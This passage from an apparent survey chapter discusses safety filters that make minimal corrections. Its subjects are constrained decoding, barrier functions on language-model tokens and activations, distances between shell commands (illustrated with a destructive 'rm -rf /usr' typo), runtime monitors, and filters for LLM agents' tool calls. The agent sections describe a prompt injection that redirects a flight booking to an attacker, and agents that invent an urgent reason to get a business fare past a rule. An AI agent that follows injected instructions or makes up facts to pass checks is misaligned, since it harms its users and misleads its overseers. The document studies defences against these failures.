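The last three scores are too close to separate, but token masking is clearly worse, by about five percentage points. Here the model already followed the grammar about half the time, so exact sampling took little computation. CARS works poorly when text can violate a constraint only near its end, because each failure then rules out just one of very many paths. With one database grammar, no exact method got 100 valid samples from the Qwen models within 2,000 drafts.

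Parys and colleagues point out that CARS remains exact even when nobody can check an unfinished text, although it learns less from each failure in that case. This matters for safety because it is often impossible to tell from the first half of a text whether the whole will be harmful.

SHIM, the method Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) present in *The Parser Already Knows*, does the computationally intensive part in advance. The model first writes 1,000 unconstrained texts for a grammar. A small model then learns to predict, from the parser's current state and the next token, whether the finished text will be valid. While the main model writes, SHIM multiplies each permitted token's probability by this prediction.

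On 14 grammars with Mistral-7B, the simpler full version of SHIM had an average KL divergence of 0.04 from the nearest valid distribution, compared with 0.16 for token masking and 0.35 for ASAp with 100 samples. Özgü and colleagues put the target distribution first in the KL formula. SHIM took 2.5 seconds per text, compared with 3.0 for token masking and 16.6 for ASAp. SHIM is still an approximation, and token masking came closer to the target on one of four database queries.

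Other methods are compromises. *AdapTrack* (2025) goes back and rewrites part of the text, depending on how much probability the constraint has removed. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2025) allows some distortion to reduce computation.

### Barrier conditions on the next token

There is no parser for insults or dangerous instructions. Filters for harmful content therefore usually rely on a *classifier*, a second model that scores the text. Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, turned such a score into a control barrier function. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the classifier's score is h, which is negative for undesirable text. In the notation used earlier for discrete-time barriers, the filter masks every token that fails

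h(text with the new token) ≥ (1 − γ) h(text so far).

If the text scores 0.5 and γ is 0.2, the filter masks any token that would take the score below 0.4, even though 0.3 would still be acceptable. This is meant to catch text that is gradually turning nasty before it becomes unacceptable.

Miyaoka and Inoue tested the filter on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, using it to generate positive text. The barrier was the classifier's score for "positive" minus the larger of its scores for "neutral" and "negative". They report that the method reduced the number of interventions needed. The guarantee covers only the classifier's score, and the classifier was trained on finished texts, so it may misjudge the partial texts it scores during generation.

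Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) prove in a longer version, *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, that their filter minimises KL(filtered‖original). The proof covers one token at a time, so the filter can still distort the probabilities of whole texts. It can also block good texts that start badly. Their example is "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", which the filter might stop at "clumsy".

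As a remedy, the model drafts blocks of several tokens, and the filter scores each block only at its end. The filter collects several acceptable blocks and picks one in proportion to its probability under the model. The model already drafts more probable blocks more often, so this weights them by probability twice. Picking uniformly at random from the accepted drafts would give the distribution over acceptable blocks with the smallest KL divergence from the model's own.

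*RBCBF* adds the option of returning to an earlier point in the text. It treats a harmful ending as the result of risk that built up over the whole text, and uses that risk to choose where to intervene. This addresses the main weakness of a filter that acts only on the next token, which is that the text may be heading toward a harmful ending before any single token looks wrong.

### Barrier conditions on activations

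Some filters instead change a model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. The model calculates its token probabilities from these numbers. Activations vary continuously, so a filter can apply the ordinary projection formula to them.

*Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada, 2025) describes the model's layers as a continuous flow, with network depth as time. A classifier estimates the text's toxicity from the last token's activations, but the filter can change only the first token's activations. According to the survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), the main result is that, under mild conditions, the classifier is a valid barrier for almost every choice of the model's weights. Because the filter affects the last token only indirectly, the barrier has relative degree two, like a car's distance to a wall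 when the driver controls only acceleration.

That filter lets the toxicity score come arbitrarily close to its limit. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) adds a minimum clearance using a *barrier Lyapunov function*, a penalty that grows without bound as the score approaches the edge of the clearance zone. The permitted corrections again form a half-space, and the filter picks the smallest one.

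The test model is a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) and is about as small as one can be, with two tokens and one attention head. Each token is a point on a circle. The toxicity limit was 0.5 and the minimum clearance was 0.1. The table compares the two filters over 150 undisturbed runs and over 40 runs at each size of adversarial disturbance.

| | Ordinary barrier | Barrier Lyapunov |
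|---|---|---|
| Median closest approach to the limit | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Runs over the limit, undisturbed | 0% | 0% |
| Runs over the limit, disturbance of 0.1 | 55% | 18% |
| Runs over the limit, disturbance of 0.2 | 78% | 65% |
| Typical size of the correction (root mean square) | 0.43 | 24.2 |

Each filter makes the smallest correction that its own constraint allows, but the second filter's corrections are about 56 times as large. Without a disturbance, there were no violations for the corrections to prevent. The score entered the clearance zone in 1.3 per cent of the undisturbed runs, although the theory rules this out. Singh and colleagues suspect that the time steps caused this, because their proof assumes a filter that acts continuously. The proof also assumes that corrections can be arbitrarily large, and Singh and colleagues make no claim about deployed language models.

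In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) train small neural networks to separate the activations of full-size language models on safe and unsafe answers, and use these networks as barriers. When the activations cross into the unsafe region, the filter calculates the smallest change, by Euclidean distance, that satisfies the barrier condition. A formula gives this change directly for one or two barriers, and the researchers merge three or more into one with a smooth version of the minimum. Because the filter acts only once h is negative, a larger α strengthens the correction, whereas for the robot on the track it allowed a faster approach to the wall.

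In tests on four families of models against ten kinds of *jailbreak* (prompts designed to get harmful answers), the filter substantially reduced the attackers' success rate and preserved the models' performance on benchmarks of general knowledge and school mathematics. It computed its corrections 58 to 79 times faster than the closest earlier method, which searches step by step for the nearest safe activations.

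The filter's guarantee depends on the learned barriers, which are trained on coarse labels. Each answer is labeled safe or unsafe as a whole, and every token in it gets that label. The polite opening words of a harmful answer therefore count as unsafe, so the filter may learn to correct text that is still harmless.

The size of a change in activations also may not reflect how much it changes the text for the reader. A small change in one direction might replace "do" with "don't", while a large one in another direction might barely affect any token's probability. A designer could weight each direction by its effect on the next token's probabilities, much as Lin and Xu weight steering and braking by their effect on the task. For small corrections, the smallest change in activations would then be approximately the smallest change in the next token's distribution, measured by KL divergence.

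## Distance between commands, strings and sequences of actions

Every filter that executes the nearest safe action relies on an assumption about distance: actions that are close together have similar effects. In symbols, some moderate number L satisfies

difference in effect ≤ L × distance between the actions.

The car approaching the wall meets this condition. With half-second steps, changing its acceleration by 1 metre per second squared changes its speed at the next step by 0.5 metres per second and its position by 0.125 metres. A small correction therefore gives drivers almost the motion they asked for. Typed commands don't meet the condition, because a single character can determine whether a computer deletes one folder or most of its software.

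### One stray space

In May 2011, the installer of Bumblebee, a graphics driver project for Linux, wiped out parts of some users' systems. ShellCheck's *SC2114*, a help page for a program that looks for mistakes in scripts, reproduces the faulty line:

`rm -rf /usr /lib/nvidia-current/xorg/xorg`

The command `rm` deletes files. The `r` option includes folders and their contents, and `f` turns off confirmation prompts and errors about missing files. The installer should have deleted one driver folder, `/usr/lib/nvidia-current/xorg/xorg`. The space after `/usr` splits that path in two, so the command also targets `/usr`, the folder that holds most of a Linux system's installed programs.

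The developer, Martin (2011), apologised in *nvidia/nvidia systems* to a user who had lost their /usr folder while trying Bumblebee. In *The /usr bug*, Martin (2011) said no more than a handful of people were affected.

*Bad coding day* (2011), a mailing-list thread about the bug, describes a similar slip from 2002. A programmer working in the folder /usr/lib typed `sudo rm -rf medusa/ *`. The asterisk stands for everything in the current folder, so the command deletes the medusa folder and then everything else in /usr/lib.

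The thread also points to a story in a dictionary of hacker slang about DWIM ("do what I mean"), a program that corrected typing mistakes. A user typed `delete *$` to remove old backup files, whose names ended in a dollar sign. There were no such files, so DWIM corrected the command to `delete *`, a valid command one character away from the original, and began deleting every file on the disk.

Commands that share no words can also have the same effect. In a folder that contains only the file notes.txt, `rm notes.txt` and `find . -type f -delete` both delete that file.

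### Four distances on the same commands

Defining some distance between commands is easy, and there are at least four candidates:

- The *Hamming distance* is the number of fields that differ, after splitting each command into a program, its options and its arguments.
- The *edit distance* is the smallest number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one command into the other.
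- The *embedding distance* is the distance between two lists of numbers that a neural network computes from the commands. Training places texts with similar meanings close together.
- The *effect distance* is the difference between the states in which the two commands leave the system.

Suppose a filter stops the Bumblebee line and must choose a replacement. The /usr folder holds 100,000 files, including 70,000 in /usr/share, which contains files such as manuals and icons, and 100 in the driver folder. The second path in the faulty line doesn't exist. The safety rule protects everything in /usr except /usr/share and the driver folder. The table compares four commands with the faulty one. The effect distance between two commands is the number of files that exactly one of the two deletes.

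| Command | Safe | Hamming | Edit | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf /usr` | no | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| `rm -rf /us /lib/nvidia-current/xorg/xorg` | yes | 1 | 1 | 100,000 |
| `rm -rf /usr/share /lib/nvidia-current/xorg/xorg` | yes | 1 | 6 | 30,000 |
| `rm -rf /usr/lib/nvidia-current/xorg/xorg` | yes | 2 | 1 | 99,900 |

The developer meant the last command, but none of these three distances makes it the single smallest correction. By Hamming distance, either of the other two safe commands is a smaller correction. By edit distance, the intended command ties with one that does nothing because it tries to delete the nonexistent folder /us.

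Under effect distance, the filter chooses the command that deletes 70,000 manuals and icons, because its effect is closest to deleting everything. Effect distance is the most faithful measure of what a command does. That is a weakness here because the proposal came from an error, and the filter preserves as much of that error as the safety rule allows.

Edit distance does better here because the error was a typo, and typos usually change only a character or two. It would not help if an agent misunderstood its instructions and named the wrong folder, since the right folder could have a completely different name. A distance can recover the intended command only if it reflects how the error arose.

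Effect distance also depends on the state of the machine. The two commands that delete notes.txt have the same effect if it is the only file in the folder, but very different effects if there are a thousand others. A filter therefore has to predict a command's effect or test the command somewhere harmless. The evaluation of *CARE* (2026), a system that checks shell commands before an agent runs them, includes tests that run attack commands in isolated containers to measure how much harm they do. These tests show only the effects on files and services inside the container.

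*CARE* also tests for the opposite error with 170 harmless commands that contain dangerous-looking words, such as one that finds temporary files and passes them to `rm`. A filter that judged commands by their character-by-character distance from known dangerous ones would probably block many of these.

Once a command affects more than files, effect distance has the same units problem as comparing steering with braking, because somebody has to decide how many deleted files count as much as one email sent to the wrong person.

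### Do embeddings capture what a command does?

The table omits embedding distance because its values depend on the network used to compute the embeddings. Embeddings are attractive because they can capture the related meanings of `rm` and `find … -delete` without either command being run.

*CogTax* (2026) sorted 585 commands for computing courses into four levels of a cognitive taxonomy. Syntax trees, which represent a command's grammatical structure, could not distinguish commands with the same structure but different meanings. A simple linear classifier could distinguish them using embeddings, but embeddings may represent structure poorly when a command chains several simple programs together or redirects their output.

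Normalising commands before embedding them removes details specific to each instance, so that the embedding reflects the type of operation. This is sensible for grading exercises, but a safety filter needs some of those details. If normalisation removes folder names, deleting /usr and deleting a temporary folder look alike.

*Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) uses embeddings to judge whether experience with one software tool carries over to another. In one example, two tools share keywords but have a similarity of only 0.56, because one extracts and the other generates. Two almost synonymous tools score 0.86. A third pair, which scores 0.76, involves a service about historical figures that can also answer a question about family relationships.

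Three chosen examples are weak evidence, and they compare whole tools instead of two uses of the same tool. The hard case for a filter is a pair like the two Bumblebee lines, which contain the same program and almost the same characters. Neither experiment was designed to test such pairs. A filter should therefore use embeddings only to suggest replacements, and should check safety by another method.

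### The nearest of a million actions

Reinforcement learning researchers faced a related problem when agents had too many discrete actions to evaluate one by one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Large Discrete Action Spaces* (Dulac-Arnold, Evans and colleagues, 2015) represents every action as a point in a continuous space. The policy outputs a point in that space, which usually doesn't correspond to any real action. The algorithm then finds the k nearest real actions by Euclidean distance, and a critic network picks the one with the highest estimated long-run reward. With an approximate search, lookup time grows logarithmically with the number of actions.

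Taking the single nearest action would be simpler, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn against it. Two actions may be neighbours in the embedding even though, in some states, one of them is much worse than the other. They work out how much the extra candidates help in a simplified case. Suppose each neighbour is bad with probability p, in which case its value is c below that of the policy's point. The values of the others are spread evenly within b of it. On average, the best of k neighbours then falls short of the highest possible value by

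pᵏ(c − b) + (2b/(k + 1)) × (1 − pᵏ⁺¹)/(1 − p).

With p = 0.1, b = 1 and c = 10, the shortfall is 2.0 for the nearest action alone, 0.37 for the best of five and 0.11 for the best of twenty. Most of the gain comes from the first few candidates, because all five are bad in only one of 100,000 cases. In the experiments, looking at 5 or 10 per cent of the actions performed about as well as looking at all of them.

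An embedding may carry little information about the effects of actions, as one of the test tasks shows. An agent crossed a grid by choosing a whole plan of 20 moves at once, each either down or right, which gives about a million plans. The researchers coded "down" and "right" as (0, 1) and (1, 0) and joined the 20 codes into one vector. The distance between two plans is then the square root of twice the number of moves that differ, so it ranks plans just as Hamming distance does. Changing the first move shifts the whole path and changing the last shifts only the final square, but the distance from the original plan is the same in both cases. The agent still learned to cope with this coding, which the researchers say they chose arbitrarily.

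A safety filter could use the same method, replacing an unsafe action with whichever of the k nearest safe actions the critic rates highest. With k = 1 this is projection, and with k equal to the number of safe actions the filter ignores the proposal and maximises the critic's estimate. *Breaking the Grid* (2026), for example, still uses the method as a baseline. The critic is a problem for delete commands because it learns that an action is bad by seeing what happens after someone tries it.

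### Suppressing and inserting actions

A command that is harmless on its own can be part of a harmful sequence, so a filter may have to correct the sequence. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003), a computer security paper on this problem, describes monitors that read a program's actions one at a time and pass on an edited version. A *truncation automaton* can only stop the program. A *suppression automaton* can also drop individual actions, and an *insertion automaton* can stop the program or add actions. An *edit automaton* can do all three.

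For example, suppose a login system requires every user to log in with authentication. If a program starts with an unauthenticated login, the monitor can't yet determine whether an authenticated one will follow. Letting the first login through might break the rule, but stopping the program might cut off a valid sequence. A suppression automaton drops the first login and waits. If the authenticated login comes, dropping the first one does no harm, because in this system the second login makes the first redundant.

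Inserting an action can solve the same kind of problem. On a San Francisco cable car, a passenger may show a ticket before or after boarding. When someone boards without having shown one, an insertion automaton adds the action of showing it to the driver. If the passenger shows the ticket later anyway, the extra showing does no harm. (This works better for programs than for passengers.)

Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to have *soundness*, meaning that everything it outputs obeys the policy, and *transparency*, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any sequence that already obeys the policy. Transparency allows some changes, because different sequences can mean the same thing. Closing a file twice may be equivalent to closing it once, and the order in which a program opens two files may not matter. Such equivalent sequences have an effect distance of zero even though their edit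 distance is positive.

A monitor can enforce more policies if it may hold actions back until it has seen later ones. Interactive programs often require it to pass on each action of a valid sequence before seeing the next. Under that requirement, if the program may perform any actions in any order, the ability to suppress and insert actions doesn't let the monitor enforce any additional policies. It can enforce only policies whose violations are irreversible. If a bad beginning could still turn into a valid sequence, the monitor would have to correct it at once in case the program stopped there. But the program might have been about to complete a valid sequence, and the monitor would then have altered its beginning.

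### What transparency leaves open

Soundness and transparency require a monitor to make an invalid sequence valid, but they don't restrict how it does so. Bielova and Massacci (2012) point out that the theory therefore can't distinguish a monitor that makes a small change from one that discards the whole sequence. This is a serious gap, since correcting invalid sequences is the reason for having a monitor.

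*A Modular Runtime Enforcement Model using Multi-Traces*, by Taleb, Hallé and Khoury, gives the example of a policy that a program must close every file it opens. Suppose a program opens, writes and closes file A, then opens and writes file B and stops. The monitor could append the missing close (one edit), remove the opening of B and the write to it (two edits), or delete all five actions. It could also output an unrelated sequence of actions on file C. All of these corrections are sound, and transparency doesn't apply because the original sequence was invalid.

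Bielova and Massacci's 2012 remedy was a monitor for policies that describe a repeated routine. It removes the faulty repetitions and keeps the good ones. In *Predictability of Enforcement* (2011), they had proposed a third requirement, predictability, after working with a hospital on an e-health system. Predictability means "no surprises on bad input". Its definition, which follows continuity in calculus, requires that an almost valid sequence lead to an output close to the valid sequence it resembles.

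That is the assumption behind projection, now required of the monitor. The textbook definition of continuity is too weak for edit distance. It requires outputs to be close only when inputs are close enough, and a designer could set "close enough" to less than one edit, so that only identical inputs qualify. A useful requirement needs a numerical limit, such as at most three edits to an input that is one edit from a valid sequence. No fixed limit works for every input, because a program that leaves a hundred files open needs a hundred more actions to close them.

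Counting edits also doesn't always determine which correction to make. Taleb and colleagues give the example of a policy that forbids a program to send data over the network after reading a secret file unless it logs the transmission first. If a program reads the file and is about to send data, the monitor can insert a log entry, suppress the transmission, or suppress the reading if it has held that action back. Each option takes one edit, but inserting the log entry lets the secret leak and leaves a record, while suppressing the transmission prevents the leak.

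Taleb and colleagues separate the choice of correction from the policy. Their system generates every modification the monitor is allowed to make, discards the sequences that violate the policy, and ranks the rest by a user-defined preference. A faulty agent can't influence this ranking because it comes from the person responsible for the system. In the earlier shield that executes the highest-ranked safe action, the agent supplied the ranking.

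Drábik and colleagues had earlier assigned a cost to each of the monitor's actions and minimised the total. Taleb and colleagues consider fixed costs too limiting, because the value of a correction depends on the context. Their own method has to handle many candidate sequences, about a million if the monitor may keep or drop each of just 20 actions. It stores them as a tree, in which sequences with the same beginning share a branch, and prunes a branch as soon as it irreversibly violates the policy.

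### Returning control within k steps

A traffic light can't stop or wait for the next action, because it has to show something at every moment. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) developed filters for such *reactive systems*. Their shield sits behind a controller too complex to verify and corrects its output immediately, "only if necessary, and as little as possible".

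In the main example, a highway crosses a farm road, and each road has a light that is either red or green. The two lights may never be green at once. Both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches. Green may not pass from one road to the other without a step in which both lights are red.

Suppose the farm road has the green light and the controller mistakenly proposes green for both roads. The shield can turn only the highway's light red, which changes one light, or turn both red, which changes two. Changing one light is the smaller correction at this step, but it may lead to a second. If the controller next gives the green light to the highway alone, the shield will have to correct that output too, because the farm road was green a moment before. If the shield had turned both lights red, it could let that output through, and the single mistake would need only one correction.

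Bloem and colleagues call a shield *k-stabilising* if it changes the output for at most k consecutive steps after a violation has become unavoidable. If the controller makes a second mistake during those steps, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer limits its corrections. Their software looks for a shield with k = 1 and raises k until it finds one. For the traffic light, it found one with k = 1 in a fraction of a second.

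After a mistake, the shield cannot determine which valid output was intended, so it tracks every possibility and drops those that later outputs contradict. It counts a second mistake only when an output fits none of the remaining possibilities. The researchers call this "innocent until proved guilty". It is a cautious version of the premise that a proposal reflects a goal, since the shield leaves the goal open until there is more evidence.

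The number k limits how long a correction lasts, not how large it is, so changing two lights within the k steps counts no more than changing one. The general framework allows other measures, as long as the distance between two output sequences grows at every step where they differ. However, the software minimises only the duration.

A one-step correction can have longer effects. In another test, the shield enforced rules for a circuit that decides which component may use a shared data connection. Because of a planted bug, the circuit tried to start a new transfer before the previous one had ended. The shield blocked the new transfer by changing one output for one step. The circuit still recorded the transfer as started and waited for it to finish before starting another, so its state did not match the shield's until the blocked transfer would have ended.

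Finding a shield can also take too long. For three of the nine sets of rules for this circuit, the software did not find one within an hour.

For some rules, there is no k-stabilising shield for any k. Suppose a machine has two signals and must either always switch on the first without the second, or never switch on the first at all. It starts by switching on both, which breaks the rule. If the shield switches off the second signal, the first must stay on from then on. The machine may then leave the first signal off at every later step, and the shield would have to override it forever. Switching off the first signal fails in the same way if the machine then keeps it on. As with the car heading for the pillar, the shield has to choose an option before anyone can tell which one the decision-maker would have taken, but here it can never switch to the other.

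## Correcting a language model agent's tool call

A filter can stop a language model agent's tool call, send back the rule that the call breaks, and let the agent use that explanation to write another call. A shield for a traffic light has to choose the correction itself because the light can't read an explanation.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to book a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no reason for the higher fare. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, use this example with a company travel manual that has three rules:

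1. Check the distance before making any booking.
2. Don't fly if the distance is under 500 kilometres.
3. Book business class only if the reason is urgent and no economy seat is left.

The agent has checked the distance, which is 700 kilometres, and proposes this call:

`book_flight(origin="Toronto", destination="Chicago", class="business")`

### Five ways to correct one booking

| Response | What happens | In what sense it is small |
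|---|---|---|
| Block the call | Nobody books anything | The world stays as it was |
| Rewrite an argument | The filter books economy instead | Only one field of the call changes |
| Substitute another call | The filter books a train | The employee still gets to Chicago |
| Send advice | The agent reads the rule and proposes a new call | The filter edits nothing, and the agent keeps the choice |
| Ask a person | A manager approves or rejects the fare | The call may run exactly as written |

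No single measure of distance ranks these responses. Blocking the call changes the world least but leaves the employee without a trip. Asking a person may leave the call unchanged, but it takes their time, and pilots' intolerance of false pull-ups suggests that a filter can't ask often.

Rewriting an argument is the closest counterpart of projection, with distance measured by the number of fields that differ. Changing a business-class booking to economy alters one field, but so does changing it to first class. If the booking tool also has a field for an urgent reason, filling it in alters just one field too, and makes the call look compliant by inventing a fact. Anand and colleagues found that agents without a filter often made up an urgent need when the booking tool rejected business class for lack of one.

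### Turning the manual into a filter

Anand and colleagues' filter, MENTOR, combines advice with repaired arguments. Language models translate the written manual into formal rules once, before any agent runs. One model writes the rules. A second writes sample runs and labels each as compliant or not, and an ordinary program checks whether applying the rules produces the same labels. A third model resolves any mismatches. The process stops when the rules and labels agree or after a fixed number of rounds. Agreement is some evidence, but not proof, that the rules match the manual.

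Some of the rules concern the order of events. MENTOR states them in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. For a trip from x to y, they are:

- not (book a train or flight from x to y) **W** (check the distance from x to y)
- **G** (the distance from x to y is under 500 km → **G** not (book a flight from x to y))
- **F** (a train or flight booking from x to y succeeds)

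**W** means that the first part must hold until the second happens, or for the whole run if the second never happens. **G** means "always from now on" and **F** means "at some point before the end". The last formula comes from the employee's request. Without it, an agent could satisfy the manual by checking the distance and stopping. The formulas apply to each route separately, so checking Toronto–Chicago doesn't permit a booking to Montreal.

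Other rules concern arguments. The rule about fares becomes

class = business → business_allowed,

where business_allowed is true only if the run so far has established both an urgent reason and a lack of economy seats.

A program then turns the temporal formulas into a game on a finite graph. The agent's move is a call, and the environment's move is the result, such as a short distance or a failed booking. Each position in the game records what the formulas still require. A call is *unsafe* if it breaks a formula or makes a later breach unavoidable, and *progressing* if it brings the agent closer to something still required. At the start, both kinds of booking and ending the task are unsafe, while checking the distance is progressing. After the check, booking the flight is progressing, and ending the task remains unsafe until a booking succeeds.

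This is the safe set from the delivery drone example, with tool results in place of wind. The agent may make any safe call, whether or not it is progressing, so the filter is least restrictive, relative to the formulas, in the order of calls it allows.

When the agent runs, another language model, the *labeller*, converts the employee's request into a structured record: Toronto, Chicago, business class, not urgent. It also converts results written in prose, for example by recording that a distance is at least 500 kilometres. The checks that follow are deterministic.

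If an argument breaks a rule, a solver looks for values that satisfy the constraints. It treats the route and the established facts as fixed and the fare class as an unknown, so it can suggest economy but can't invent an urgent reason. Anand and colleagues describe a search for admissible values but give no distance measure for choosing among them. The fare rule above would also allow first class, so another rule or the tool's list of fares has to exclude it.

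### Advice by message or by token

MENTOR can deliver corrections in two ways. In the first, it blocks the call and sends a message that quotes the rule and gives a permitted call, such as the same booking in economy. If the agent makes a safe call while something is still outstanding, MENTOR lets the call run and adds a reminder to the result.

The second way requires access to the model's token probabilities. MENTOR masks tokens that can lead only to unsafe tool names. It also raises the probability of tokens that begin a call that makes progress, from p to p + 0.5b, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The counter b starts at 1 and grows with every step at which the agent doesn't make that call. Suppose the agent has already checked the distance, and would check it again with probability 0.7 and book the flight with probability 0.3. MENTOR raises the probability of booking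 to 0.53. If the agent checks again anyway, the same starting probabilities give a 0.65 probability of booking at the next step.

Both calls are safe, so a plain mask would have left their probabilities unchanged. The boost changes safe behaviour to get the task done, so it isn't a minimal correction by any measure used so far. The final check is still needed, because MENTOR restricts each argument separately and the agent can combine permitted values into a forbidden call.

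### What the advice achieves

Anand and colleagues report Pass^5, the probability that an agent completes a task and complies with the manual in all five runs. The table gives Pass^5 in per cent for Gemma 4, a small open model, on two sets of workplace tasks. AgentSpec enforces rules written in its own language. Progent uses a language model to write and update limits on each call, and DynaGuard uses a language model to judge the calls directly.

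| Filter | Operations | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 16 |
| AgentSpec | 62 | 19 |
| Progent | 47 | 21 |
| DynaGuard | 28 | 19 |
| MENTOR, by message | 72 | 40 |
| MENTOR, by token | 57 | 25 |

The standard errors are 5 to 7 points. Chance would not easily explain the message version's gains over no filter on either set of tasks, but it could explain that version's lead over AgentSpec on the operations tasks and the token version's smaller gains over no filter.

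A task much like the Chicago booking shows where the other filters fell short. AgentSpec blocked business class in 13 of 20 runs but offered no alternative, and five runs ended without any flight. Progent's rules checked only that the fare was economy, business or first, so they let business through. DynaGuard gives reasons, but its judge doesn't receive earlier blocked calls and can misread the manual. On another airline task, it blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, so the task failed even though each block looks like a modest intervention.

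In several cases MENTOR helped little. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 23 to 26 per cent on the retail tasks. With Qwen3.6 on a slightly smaller set of operations tasks, AgentSpec reached 77 per cent and MENTOR 70, a difference within the margin of error. Gemma 4's retail score of 40 per cent is also uncertain, because the message version scores only 25 or 26 per cent on the same tasks in an appendix that compares labellers.

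The best way to deliver a correction depends on the agent, and a message is a small intervention only if the agent can act on it. Llama 3.1, a weaker model, often repeated blocked calls despite the messages. On one set of tasks, it scored 9 to 14 per cent with messages and 42 per cent with token masking.

MENTOR also depends heavily on its language models. With Qwen3 as the agent, 64 per cent of the operations tasks succeeded all three times under rules written by Claude Opus 5, compared with 34 per cent under rules written by Claude Sonnet. On another set of tasks, replacing GPT-4.1 as the labeller with an ordinary open model cut this success rate from 80 per cent to 7 per cent or less, although a small open model trained for the job reached 68 per cent. If the labeller records the request wrongly, every later check compares the agent's calls with the wrong facts.

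### A call that an attacker has shaped

So far the agent has made mistakes or, at worst, been dishonest about the urgent reason. Now suppose it reads an airline's web page where an attacker has hidden an instruction to book the seat for M. Cole. The hidden text is a *prompt injection*, text that gets an agent to follow someone else's instructions. The agent proposes a business-class seat for Cole.

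| Fare and passenger | Allowed by the manual | Fields changed from the proposal | Fields changed from the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business, Cole (proposal) | no | 0 | 1 |
| Economy, Cole | yes | 1 | 2 |
| Economy, employee | yes | 2 | 1 |
| Business, employee (request) | no | 1 | 0 |

The manual has no rule about passengers, so a filter that executes the permitted call closest to the agent's proposal buys the attacker an economy ticket. A filter that starts from the employee's request books economy for the employee. Each filter changes one field, the first in the proposed call and the second in the employee's request.

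An engineer could add a rule that the passenger must match the request, and MENTOR could enforce it. This rule would stop this attack but not attacks the engineer didn't foresee. Under the three rules above, the agent could also book Cole an economy flight to Miami, as long as it checked the distance first. MENTOR would still require the trip to Chicago afterward, because the requirement to complete a booking does refer to the request.

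The first premise behind small corrections was that the proposal reflects the decision-maker's goal. When an agent follows an attacker's instructions instead, there is little point in staying close to its proposal. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 51 ordinary tasks, each combined with 40 attackers' instructions. When the instructions arrived in tool results, Qwen3-32B without a filter carried out the attacker's task 99.5 per cent of the time and completed the user's task 1.6 per cent of the time.

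### Revising the plan

TRIAD, the system of Sun and colleagues, checks the agent's plan before each tool call. A guard model reads the user's request, the history, the plan and the proposed call. It writes an analysis that covers what the user wants and whether the call serves it, and then makes one of three decisions:

- *Proceed* lets the call run.
- *Update* sends the analysis to the agent, which writes a new plan and call for the guard to check. The agent gets at most three attempts.
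- *Refuse* makes the agent decline the task and stop.

Refusal is for requests that are entirely harmful. Cole's ticket calls for an update because the employee's trip is legitimate and only the passenger's name came from the attacker. In tests, 93 per cent of updates led to a decision to proceed or refuse after one revision.

TRIAD cut the average success rate of attackers from 74.45 to 10.42 per cent and raised that of users from 28.45 to 68.60 per cent, across four agents and two kinds of injection. The table gives the percentages for instructions hidden in tool results. ToolSafe is an earlier system that also sends feedback to the agent.

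| Agent | Attacks, no filter | Attacks, ToolSafe | Attacks, TRIAD | Tasks, no filter | Tasks, ToolSafe | Tasks, TRIAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 99.5 | 10.2 | 6.1 | 1.6 | 16.0 | 61.6 |
| Kimi-2.5 | 60.2 | 2.9 | 7.7 | 57.7 | 10.1 | 75.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 88.7 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 36.4 | 10.2 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27.4 | not reported | 11.4 | 70.4 | not reported | 72.8 |

ToolSafe stopped more attacks than TRIAD on two of the three agents tested with both, but it left most of the users' tasks unfinished. GPT-5.1's task completion improved little because it already resisted most of these attacks.

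ToolSafe does better in its developers' own tests. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) used the same guard model either to abort the run or to send its analysis to the agent as feedback. With GPT-4o as the agent on a standard set of injection tests, attacks succeeded about 1 per cent of the time either way, compared with 56 per cent without a guard. The agent completed 43 per cent of users' tasks with feedback, 21 per cent when the guard aborted and 27 per cent without a guard, so feedback saved tasks that the attack would have ruined.

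The content of the feedback matters too. When Mou and colleagues sent only a safety rating instead of the full analysis, the success rate of attacks on another agent rose from 7 to 26 per cent, and the agent completed slightly fewer tasks.

The two papers' figures for ToolSafe aren't directly comparable, because the agents differed and Sun and colleagues adapted the benchmarks. But Sun and colleagues also put ToolSafe's guard model into TRIAD's own revision loop, where Qwen3-32B then refused 95 per cent of the time. A chance to revise is evidently not enough if the guard treats a contaminated task as a harmful one. Training TRIAD's guard model raised the share of users' tasks that agents completed from 27 to 73 per cent, though the trained guard let slightly more of these attacks through (7.8 per cent on average, compared with 5.4 without the training).

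### The proposal or the request

These results favour measuring a correction from the user's request, rather than from the agent's proposed call, when the agent has read text from strangers. The evidence is indirect, because neither team tested a filter that executes the permitted call nearest to the proposed one. But such a filter uses the proposed call as its guide to what the user wants, and under attack the unguarded agents' calls usually served someone else.

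The user's request isn't always a reliable reference either. In half of their injection tests, Sun and colleagues put the attacker's instruction inside the user's request. They treat this as a stress test, since attackers can rarely alter a request directly. TRIAD still raised task completion in those cases from 15 to 65 per cent, but it had to identify which part of the request to keep.

Requests also leave out details. The employee may not have mentioned a departure time, and the agent may have picked the 9:40 flight after reading the employee's calendar. If the filter measures corrections only against the request, every economy seat to Chicago is an equally small correction, and the filter might discard the agent's choice of flight. A sensible compromise is to keep everything the user specified, as far as the rules allow, and take the remaining details from the agent's proposed call unless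 they came from text an outsider could have written. The filter must then track where each argument came from, which is harder than counting changed fields.

### Who should write the correction

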